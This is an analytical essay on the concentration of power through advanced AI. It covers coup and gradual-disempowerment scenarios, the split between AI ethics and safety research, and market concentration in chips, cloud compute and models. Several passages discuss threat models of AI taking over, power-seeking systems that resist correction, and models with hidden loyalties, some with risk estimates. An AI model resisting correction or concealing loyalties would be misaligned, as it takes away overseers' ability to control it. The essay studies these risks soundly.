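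Kulveit and colleagues argue that when the state tries to correct the economy, or voters try to correct the state, a remedy in one area can create dependence in another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be safe from poverty, but they would depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. These institutions also don't automatically protect the public from one another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence governments and popular attitudes. Industry money delayed restrictions on smoking, but many governments eventually imposed them. That gives some reason for hope, though it is unclear whether voters and officials could still make such a correction after they had lost their economic importance.

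The scenario fits the idea of concentrated power only in part. A few owners or officials might end up making the decisions, or AI systems that nobody dared to overrule might make them. A chief executive who approves whatever the system recommends, because her company would otherwise fail, has lost influence too. Some remedies would limit both outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, restricting its ownership of assets, and taxing AI-generated income to support people. But they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, since a country that gave up the economic benefits could fall behind one that didn't. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

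### Would people still have leverage?

The most direct objection to the coup argument is that coups still need people. Soldiers, mechanics, electricians and clerks keep a country running, and as long as they can refuse, they remain a check on a coup. This is a strong objection to predictions of an AI-enabled coup soon. It weakens as machines take over these jobs, and a plotter would not need to automate all of them first. Some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stood aside. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting each other and so tend to join whichever side they expect to win. A small automated force could be enough if everyone else hesitated. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how soon machines can do the work of soldiers, and on whether armies automate their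 core units before they have good safeguards.

Another objection is that AI capabilities spread quickly. Rivals usually catch up, and developers of open-weight models follow with some delay, so the public might soon have the same AI as the plotters. Davidson agrees that competition helps, and thinks that even two separate developers would greatly reduce the risk, because each could check the other's systems and the army could use both. The spread of AI reduces the danger of exclusive access, but it does little against an army that already obeys one man, because a citizen with an excellent AI model still can't replace the software in the army's robots. It may not help at all against gradual disempowerment, because the more companies and states have capable AI, the more pressure each of them is under to replace its people.

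Institutions might also adapt, as they have to earlier technologies. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet governments compete for their votes, so voting can evidently protect people who don't work. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the government needs, and many of those expect to draw pensions themselves. No one knows whether voting would still protect people if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position. Owning shares might give people some protection, but a writer cited by Kulveit and colleagues points out that England's landed aristocracy owned a great deal and still lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

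*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) objects that gradual scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues' assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped when AI could do half of all work, people would still be needed for the other half and might even earn more. But rising pay would not show that progress had stopped. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task, so workers would feel most secure shortly before they lost their leverage.

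### Estimates of the risk

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, which he called "very made up". The published notes to his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, give the same figure for the next 30 years. He considered some steps fairly likely, such as very few companies developing the most powerful AI. He gave about 40% each to two others, roughly that a leader would decide to do something outrageous and that the plan would work. Together these come to 16%, which the remaining steps would have to bring down to 10%. While explaining the estimate, he wondered whether it should be higher, since either a company or a president might try. He thinks the chance of AI itself taking over is about the same.

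On gradual loss of control, Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would slowly hand the Earth over to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. In the quoted passage, he presents this as a personal belief and gives no calculation. Critch has no earlier case of a society that stopped needing its people, whereas Davidson can at least start from the history of coups, though very few have happened in mature democracies.

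## Whether the two cases share one concern

In 2023 some campaigners argued that ethics critics and safety researchers should work together despite disagreeing about how capable AI will become, because the same few companies would be to blame whichever group was right. An alliance would be larger than either group, and its members could argue less with each other. But people can object to the same companies for reasons that lead to opposite policies.

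### The common-cause argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI harms people only because someone chooses to build it, make it more capable and put it in charge of something.
2. A few companies make most of these choices, and the people who bear the risks have no say.
3. This is true whether today's AI merely imitates text or will soon surpass human intelligence.
4. In either case, the way to prevent the harm is to curb these companies and to slow or stop their work on more powerful AI.

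Ethics critics and safety researchers should therefore campaign together, and they need not first agree on what AI can do.

If AI stays crude, companies can use the promise of AGI to excuse the harm their products already do. If AI will soon surpass people, the same companies are risking everyone's lives without asking permission. Someone who wants to restrain them doesn't have to know which is true. Supporters of this argument compare AI with solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), which they say a smaller and poorer coalition has held back for at least a decade. For AI, they suggest limits on compute, competition law, copyright suits and legal liability for what models produce.

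They also think each camp has something the other needs. Ethics critics recognised early that unaccountable companies were the source of the danger. Safety researchers add urgency and a reason to control risky research itself, instead of waiting for a product to hurt someone.

The weakest step in the argument is from a common culprit to a common remedy. Companies choose to build AI, but somebody chooses to build every product that hurts people, and a government can't work out what to do from that alone. Breaking up the largest firms would reduce their market power but might leave more developers racing one another. Stopping the training of frontier models would lower the chance of losing control of one, but employers could keep using their existing software to reject job applicants. Some safety policies would make the ethics critics' problem worse. Many safety researchers used to want only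 a few AI developers, and some have wanted to keep chip production out of developing countries.

### Firms, states and machines

The common-cause argument treats companies as the opponent. This fits the ethics critics' concerns best, although they also object to the police forces and welfare offices that buy AI. Safety researchers have a wider range of fears. Davidson thinks a head of state could carry out an AI-enabled coup more easily than a company could. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses on AI systems that seek power for themselves and pays less attention than some other writers to scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, it may be hard to say that anyone holds power.

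A company's interests differ between the two cases. A firm that sells hiring software profits whether or not the software is fair, but its executives would lose their power along with everyone else if an AI system escaped their control. Safety researchers could therefore hope to persuade companies to be careful, and many went to work for them. Ethics critics had less reason for such hope, because the harms they study are often profitable. The difference is one of degree, because a company that expects large gains from being first may accept a small risk of disaster, particularly if most of the victims would be other people. Roytburg and Miller argue that market forces favour capability over restraint because profits depend more directly on capability.

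A remedy aimed at companies can also move power to the state. If a government took over all frontier development, private firms would no longer decide alone what the systems do, which would answer part of the ethics critics' complaint. But the government would then have the AI a president would need to rule without the courts. Ethics critics would also worry, because the state detains people and takes away their children. Both camps can consistently oppose unaccountable states as well as unaccountable companies, so the common-cause argument would be stronger if it applied equally to anyone whose decisions others cannot contest.

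Even this broader version does not cover Carlsmith's fear. Voters can remove a minister and courts can fine a company, but neither can do much about a system that resists correction and is capable enough to succeed. A public laboratory with honest managers and independent inspectors could still build such a system by mistake if nobody knew how to control it. Accountability would make it easier to stop the project in time, but researchers would still need to learn how to control the system. A safety researcher who thinks this is the main problem will see a campaign against concentrated power as useful but secondary.

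### Present injustice and irreversible loss

The camps also give different accounts of what is wrong. If her complaint is correct, the deaf woman whom Intuit turned down after an AI-run interview suffered an injustice, even if a court made Intuit abandon the tool next year or she was the only person it ever affected. Safety researchers worry most about losses that no court could later put right. A ruler with an AI army might govern fairly and discriminate against no one, but if nobody could ever remove him, his subjects would have permanently lost their say in how they are governed.

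The difference matters in practice when money is short. Suppose a foundation can afford either to correct wrongful benefit decisions for 100,000 people or to reduce the chance of a permanent dictatorship in a country of 50 million from 10% to 9.9%. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points spares 50,000 people on average, so the benefits project looks twice as good. But if the foundation also counts the next four generations, who would live under the same dictatorship, the average rises to 250,000 and preventing dictatorship looks better. An ethics critic can fairly reply that the 100,000 people certainly exist, whereas the 10% is a guess. So two people could agree that unaccountable power is bad and still fund different projects.

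*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) offers a way to avoid part of this choice. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and writers on the subject usually imagine it as sudden. Toby Ord, for example, reserves the word catastrophe for "a single decisive event" and does not apply it to a series of smaller events that together do great harm. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view and proposes an accumulative one, in which smaller harms that do not look existential, and that people usually call ethical or social risks, build up until they cross a critical threshold.

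For example, AI-made fakes might leave voters unable to trust any recording, while surveillance frightens journalists and automation weakens unions. A democracy could survive any one of these changes, but after all three it might not recover from a financial crisis that it would once have survived. If catastrophe happens this way, work against surveillance is also work against existential risk. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual loss, but theirs begins when AI replaces people's work, while Kasirzadeh's begins with harms that ethics critics already study.

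Her account helps the case for an alliance only where harms add up, and many do not. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan treats the customer unjustly but brings the country no nearer to collapse. Societies also repair some harms, as many did when they eventually restricted smoking. The accumulative view therefore connects safety research with work on surveillance and disinformation more convincingly than with work on hiring tools. Ethics critics also have reason to be uneasy about this view, because it can make today's victims seem important mainly as early signs of something worse, whereas the critics argue that they matter anyway.

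### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

The two communities may not need to share a concern to form an alliance. In 2021 the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Judges reach such an agreement when they support the same verdict for different reasons and leave the deeper question open. Stix and Maas wanted the two communities to cooperate in the same way on "selected mutually beneficial AI policy projects", as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote them, while keeping their distinct perspectives.

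An ethics critic might support independent audits to find out whether a system treats deaf applicants worse, and a safety researcher might support them to find out whether it hides loyalty to someone other than its owner. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires developers of high-risk systems to show that they have managed the risks. Someone who considers catastrophe very unlikely can still support the duty to produce evidence, since a harmless system should pass easily.

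Such agreements tend to weaken once someone has to work out the details. An audit law needs a budget, a list of tests and a rule for what happens after a failure, and auditors who spend all their time looking for hidden loyalties will not have time to check for discrimination. Allies may also start to censor themselves. A safety researcher might stop mentioning extinction because the ethics critics in the coalition find it embarrassing, and the public would hear less of what she believes. People who favour coalitions answer that working with outsiders brings in knowledge that neither group has alone, which is true but does not remove these problems.

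Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two fields to distinguish disputes about facts from conflicts of values, so that cooperation does not turn into false consensus. This distinction helps predict which agreements will last. Whether AI will soon be able to replace soldiers is a factual question, and time may settle it. Whether preventing a certain harm to a few people today should take priority over preventing a possible harm to everyone later is a question of values, which no discovery about AI will settle.

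### Whether safety serves the powerful

The common-cause argument also assumes that safety researchers oppose concentrated power. Gebru and Torres dispute this in their 2024 paper on the ideologies behind AGI, which treats talk of safety as a cover for centralising power. A company can present its own race to the frontier as a public service by arguing that AGI is inevitable, so careful people have a duty to build it before careless people build it dangerously.

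In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) list Gebru and Torres among the scholars who criticised the safety field's ties to effective altruism and longtermism for producing researchers who think alike and for excluding outsiders. Bo and colleagues add that the field has since broadened, for example by taking up technical work on governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to assume all safety researchers are committed longtermists, and warn that confrontation can turn into attributing bad motives to the field's founders.

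Forethought's work on coups is probably better evidence against the charge. Its researchers think the chief executives of AI companies might plot one, and they want security systems that can stop them. An ideology that simply served those executives would be unlikely to produce such proposals. However, one research institute's work cannot show that the charge is false of the whole movement. The charge also concerns effects as much as intentions, and sincere people could still have given companies a respectable reason to grow.

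Gebru and Torres also argue that attention to future catastrophe obscures harms that AI is already causing. *Nature* took a similar position in a 2023 editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, which told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe has this effect on the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

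Participants who read about AI catastrophe did not become less worried about present harms such as bias, and participants in general were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. This is good evidence that talk of extinction does not distract ordinary readers from present harms, but much weaker evidence about the policymakers and funders who concern the ethics critics most. A minister has limited time for AI and a foundation has a fixed budget, so either could neglect present harms while caring about them as much as ever. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also unlike hearing the same message from advisers for years.

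Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI alignment and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, made a related criticism from inside the safety community. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, which he wrote while at OpenAI, he called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, without implying that its members are selfish. He argued that people who judge actions by their consequences, believe that time is short and concentrate on persuading elites will naturally seek influential positions. He expected other people to resist this, and struggles over AI to become fiercer as it grew more important. He recommended that the community win legitimacy by informing the public, help create safeguards against concentrated power, and care more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they share its views.

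Some readers replied that OpenAI, Ngo's employer at the time, was seeking far more power than any group of safety researchers, and that advice to be cooperative could easily become advice not to lobby for rules that companies dislike. Others thought the problem was seeking power in the wrong way. Ngo answered that people usually overestimate their ability to gain power without provoking resistance, however clever their approach. Since leaving OpenAI he has gone further and written that AGI companies "heavily captured" AI safety. This claim from a former insider supports part of what Gebru and Torres allege, although it describes a community that companies co-opted, not one that set out to serve them.

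Any group that wants to restrain powerful companies has to acquire some power itself. Trade unions do, and so does the AI Now Institute when it drafts laws for towns to adopt. Both camps judge companies by whether other people can contest what they do, and it is reasonable to judge these groups the same way. Opponents can read a published bill and argue against it, but they have much less chance of contesting an informal network that places its friends in government offices, even if those friends mean well.

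### What the research literature shows

If the two communities shared a concern with power, it should show in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have the broadest data on this, a collection running to July 2025. It contains 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences, FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier open collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, read the full text of all but 19 papers and scored each from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field's positions and on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Treating scores of 3 and 4 as high and the rest as low on each scale sorts the papers into four modes.

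| Mode | Engagement | Combination | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengagement therefore accounts for 95.4% of the papers, but this partly reflects specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper can score low without any such refusal. A paper on how robots handle noisy sensors counts as disengaged even if its authors have nothing against ethics research. A paper that cites the other field only in passing also counts as disengaged, and about a fifth of the ethics papers and a third of the safety papers do this.

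The two researchers checked the model's scores on 272 papers, including all 172 that it first put in one of the three rarer modes and 100 that it classified as disengaged. Their agreement with the model had a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 on engagement and 0.38 on combination. Where they disagreed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The earlier figures are the better guide to independent agreement, because the later ones partly reflect the influence of the model's reasons. They are modest, though the sample contained most of the difficult cases. A few errors among the 100 disengaged papers would matter for the small groups, since one missed paper there would suggest about 34 more in the whole collection, and the entire bridging group has 59. The main result would hold, because disengaged papers would still make up more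 than 94% of the collection.

Power is not among the seven shared risks that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh discuss when they compare the subjects of the two fields. Those include opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. But each field has its own category that is closely related to power. They applied the ethics label for corporate capture of governance and regulation 75 times, and the safety label for political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups 20 times. The comparison allowed at most three labels per paper. It also used only titles and abstracts, so it would miss concerns that appear only in the main text.

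A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, analysed the full texts of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group and did find that concentration of AI power was a central subject in 14% of the coexistence papers, 19% of the confrontational ones and 15% of the bridging ones, or about 25 papers altogether. Papers that reject the other field's outlook raise the subject about as often as papers that look for common ground. The groups are too small to rank, and nobody compared this round of coding with an independent human reading, but the results show no sign that an interest in concentrated power makes researchers more conciliatory.

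The two fields engage with each other more often over values. About 31% of both bridging and confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning and people's preferences, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging papers typically apply a safety method to the question of whose values a system should follow. Confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into one target. Deciding whose values count is partly a question of power, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that most bridging papers treat alignment that way.

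Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the 163 papers' arguments into 15 themes. Only one, the balance between openness and security, appeared at significantly different rates in the three groups. Many coexistence and bridging papers discuss openness in terms of misuse and the staged release of models, and some bridging papers also discuss who controls AI and who can afford to use it. None of the 32 confrontational papers treats malicious exploitation as a central subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this theme contains the fields' main disagreement, over how much centralised control of AI is justified, and that this question still lacks technical answers.

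Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. That figure counts each collaboration across the divide once, and the separation looks milder from either side. Of the collaborations that involve a safety researcher, 26.5% are with someone outside safety, and for ethics researchers the figure is 31.8%. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link the two fields, but the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, because a few well-connected people hold most networks of this kind together. The clearer evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers can reach each other within five links, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

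Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their data cannot establish this, since people may work apart because they disagree. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which both communities attend. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than others and tended to value studies of human participants less. People who go to such a conference are probably more open to the other side than their colleagues are, so the true gap may be wider. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data show a similar pattern. None of their 59 bridging papers works on making models robust against attacks and unusual inputs, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do. Part of the quarrel between safety and ethics may therefore be an ordinary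 divide between engineers and social scientists.

Most proposals for reconciling the fields are about research practice. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint conference tracks and shared tests, such as one that checks whether a model both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups equally. They also suggest that the audits ethics researchers want should use safety researchers' tools for inspecting the inside of models. These ideas could produce better systems, but a model could pass all of these tests while one company alone decided who could use it.

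Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to the common-cause argument when they ask, but don't answer, whether researchers could place today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control on one continuum of unequal power and lost human agency. They also recommend more joint work on public oversight. By their count, 13 of the 38 safety papers in the bridging group discuss giving overseers the knowledge and authority they need, but only 1 of the 21 ethics papers in that group does. Among ethics papers that confront the safety field, 7 of 26 do.

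## How concentrated advanced AI is now

Both camps assume that a few organisations control advanced AI. In 2026 this was clearly true of chips and mostly true of data centres. It was less true of AI models, where dozens of developers competed and prices fell quickly. Nearly all published market shares are estimates, because companies disclose little, and they vary a lot depending on how the estimator defines the market.

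### Chips

The American company Nvidia designs most of the processors that run AI, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips. In 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). TSMC's share of contract chipmaking, in which a factory makes chips to other companies' designs, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The research firm TrendForce based that estimate on companies' revenue, including revenue from chips for phones and cars. TrendForce's notice *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes the industry's growth partly to a continuing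 shortage of capacity for AI processors. During a shortage, a dominant manufacturer can influence which customers grow.

The 90% figure for Nvidia leaves out the processors that Google and Amazon design for themselves. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares different chips by converting them into H100s, an Nvidia model from 2022, according to their peak speed. A million of Google's seventh-generation chips count as 2.3 million H100s. By the end of 2025, the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own designs made up almost 4 million of these, so Nvidia can have supplied at most about 80% of the total. Peak speed is an imperfect guide to performance in real work, but the comparison shows how much Nvidia's share depends on how the market is defined.

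Nvidia also depends on a few large customers. Epoch AI notes that the four or five largest account for about half of its data-centre revenue, which gives them some bargaining power, and that they have the money to develop alternatives.

### Data centres and cloud computing

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or machines they rented abroad. Epoch AI bases these figures on chipmakers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending, and uses simulations to estimate their uncertainty.

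The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These add up to about 6.1 million.

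Not all of the 20 million were running yet, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of three months, which leaves about 16 million in operation and puts the five laboratories' share at about 38%. A six-month delay would leave about 12 million in operation and raise the share to roughly half. Much of the remaining compute serves smaller developers or runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

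According to the OECD, the five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasters expected $660 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a higher projection of $770 billion for the largest cloud companies, which spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips and Musk's two Colossus data centres in Memphis held about 550,000, so each company had about 3% of the world's operating AI compute in one place.

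Renting compute makes competitors depend on one another. Google sells compute to Anthropic while its own laboratory competes with Anthropic's. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from Musk's company for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. These investments give the cloud companies a reason to keep supplying the laboratories, but they also mean that a successful new laboratory can enrich the companies it seems to challenge.

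### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so four companies with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 5,200, while four with 25% each score 2,500.

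The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. They presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points. The threshold was 1,800 from 1982 to 2010 and then 2,500 until the agencies' 2023 guidelines returned it to 1,800, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. The second Trump administration decided to keep those guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post.

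Figures for the cloud market are unusually complete. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of each company's share of worldwide cloud infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Share (%) | Contribution to the HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 |
| Oracle | 4 | 16 |
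| SpaceX/xAI | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2 each | 12 in total |
| Twelve smaller companies | about 1 each | 12 in total |
| All of these | 90 | 1,358 |

If every remaining company has less than 1%, together they add fewer than 10 points, so the index is about 1,360. Synergy rounds its shares, but even if each listed company had half a percentage point more, the index would stay below 1,500. Cloud computing is therefore not highly concentrated by the American standard. A merger between Microsoft and Google would add 2 × 19 × 16, or 608 points, and take the index to nearly 2,000, so the authorities would presume it illegal. If Amazon bought Oracle, the index would rise by only 208 points and stay below the threshold.

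The market has also become slightly less concentrated. The three largest companies' contribution fell from 1,410 points in 2025 to 1,293 in 2026, mainly because Amazon lost market share to Google. Their combined share rose from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and then returned to about 61%.

These figures are only a limited guide to concentration in AI, because Synergy also counts ordinary computing, such as hosting a shop's website. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that AI services make up only about a third of the market. A laboratory that needs hundreds of thousands of advanced chips has far fewer possible suppliers than a shop does. If only Amazon, Microsoft and Google could serve it, and their relative shares stayed the same, the index for that narrower market would be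 about 3,500. Anthropic is also less independent than its place in the list suggests, because it rents most of its machines from Amazon and Google and must pay them out of what its customers spend.

By comparison, TSMC's share alone would put the index for contract chipmaking above 5,200.

### Frontier models and the products people use

The evidence of competition is strongest in the market for AI models. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%.

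The OECD also tracks the cheapest model at each level of quality, and calls the resulting curve the AI economic frontier. Two developers had a model on the curve three years ago, and eight do now, including some from China, which is striking given how little compute Chinese companies own. A model typically stays on the curve for only a few months before a better or cheaper one replaces it. Open-weight models as a group have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in 2026, by Epoch AI's measure.

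But a cheap model of middling quality can be on this curve, so the eight developers may not all have models as capable as the best. A company choosing software to summarise documents cares about the whole curve, while someone worried about which companies could automate an army or a research laboratory cares mostly about its top end. The OECD itself calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few sellers dominate it.

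Lower prices per unit of text also don't always make AI cheaper to use. AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, process far more text than a chatbot answering a question. If the price falls by 80% but an agent uses ten times as much text as a chatbot did, the total cost doubles.

The products people use appear much more concentrated than the models. Fideres, an economic consultancy, estimates that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together accounted for about 85% of the use of consumer AI models in 2025 and 91% in 2026. Even if the three had equal shares in 2026, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least 2,760. These estimates are rough, because usage figures vary with the measure used, such as visits, messages or the amount of text, and can miss AI inside other products, such as search engines or phones.

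Google is an example of an older company catching up through products it already has. Its Gemini app had reached a billion users by November 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI's products have about as many. People can use both, and switching between chatbots is easy, but it may become harder as assistants build up a record of someone's work and preferences. The European think tank cep raises this concern in *Competition in Generative AI*, although it finds that model development has become more competitive.

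### Whether rivalry will last

The economics of AI favour large companies. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $50 a year. A company with 100 million customers must charge each of them $60 to recover its costs in one year, while one with 10 million must charge $150. The larger company can undercut the smaller one and put the profit into its next model.

Developers cannot recover their training costs by leaving the market. A developer whose model has fallen behind will therefore still sell it for anything above the cost of running it, which pushes everyone's prices down. Prices can fall quickly even when few companies can afford to enter the market, and they may rise again if the weaker ones leave.

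When Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra circulated the first draft of their study of the AI market in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large lead and most of the market. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* summarized an early version, warning that the market for the most advanced models might become extremely concentrated. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, therefore describe fierce competition, but still see economies of scale that could lead to concentration later.

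They are most concerned about two ways this could happen. The market could tip, with one company's lead attracting customers, data and skilled staff that enlarge the lead further. Or companies could integrate vertically, owning several layers of the industry, such as chips, cloud services, models and apps, and favouring their own products in each. In a post for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), the two economists urged policymakers to act quickly to prevent a "winner-take-all scenario".

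Other economists put more weight on the turnover among leading models. The OECD cites Demirer and colleagues (2025) as evidence that both the technology giants and specialised laboratories face competitive pressure. It also cites Beraja and Buera (2026) on the danger that competition in AI could erode over time, as it did in search engines and social media. The OECD itself accepts that model developers compete hard now, but expects the risks from concentrated chips, cloud services, data and skills to grow. It warns that acting too early could hamper innovation, while acting too late could make concentration difficult to undo.

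So far the evidence fits both readings, because one concerns AI models and the other concerns the hardware they run on. The laboratories have competed vigorously, but most of them have used hardware owned by a few companies. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, while the price of using AI models had fallen for two years. Strong demand could explain the increase without any abuse of market power, but the chips' owners still received more for each hour of use.

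Epoch AI illustrates how the laboratories themselves could come to dominate compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic together used 20% of the world's AI compute, and quadrupled their use each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. OpenAI grew at about that rate in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

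Two companies cannot keep growing at this pace indefinitely, though. Spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of world output, and took up most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits. Once the laboratories used most of the available compute, they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Epoch AI thinks that sustaining the earlier pace would then require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically. Such a speedup would also strengthen the safety researchers' case.

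### Control inside a company or government

Market shares show whether customers have alternatives, but not whether anyone could stop a small group from using AI to seize power, which is Forethought's concern. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of an army's AI. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 2,000 whether the systems take orders from five separate commanders or all from the president, but only in the second case could one person order the whole army to fire on a crowd.

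Market shares also leave out models that nobody can buy. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve customers. A new model that only its developer's staff can use has no market share, though it could give them exclusive capabilities. The OECD also worries about selective release, but mainly because it could give large banks or cloud companies an advantage over their competitors.

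Compute looks more concentrated from a government's point of view than from a customer's. The five companies that own 71% of it compete with one another, but all are subject to American law. If a president could direct all five, the index for control of AI compute would be above 5,000. The companies can challenge an order in court, and some of their data centres are in other countries, so that figure measures the control a government might gain by overriding those limits, not what it controls today.

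There is little direct evidence about who controls AI within companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind uses compute equal to about 1 million to 2.5 million H100s. The range is wide largely because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory that has directly disclosed its total computing capacity over several years. Even complete compute figures would not show how many people can start a large training run, alter a model's instructions or read the records of what it has done. Evidence about governments is even harder to get because much military procurement is secret.

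Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares. At OpenAI, the board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, partly because nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The employees' leverage helped Altman against the board that was supposed to supervise him, but employees could also use it against a chief executive, as long as the company cannot replace them with AI.

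## Joint statements from the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2023, people in AI ethics and AI safety complained within days of each other that a few AI companies had too much power, but they ended up quarrelling. The exchange began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

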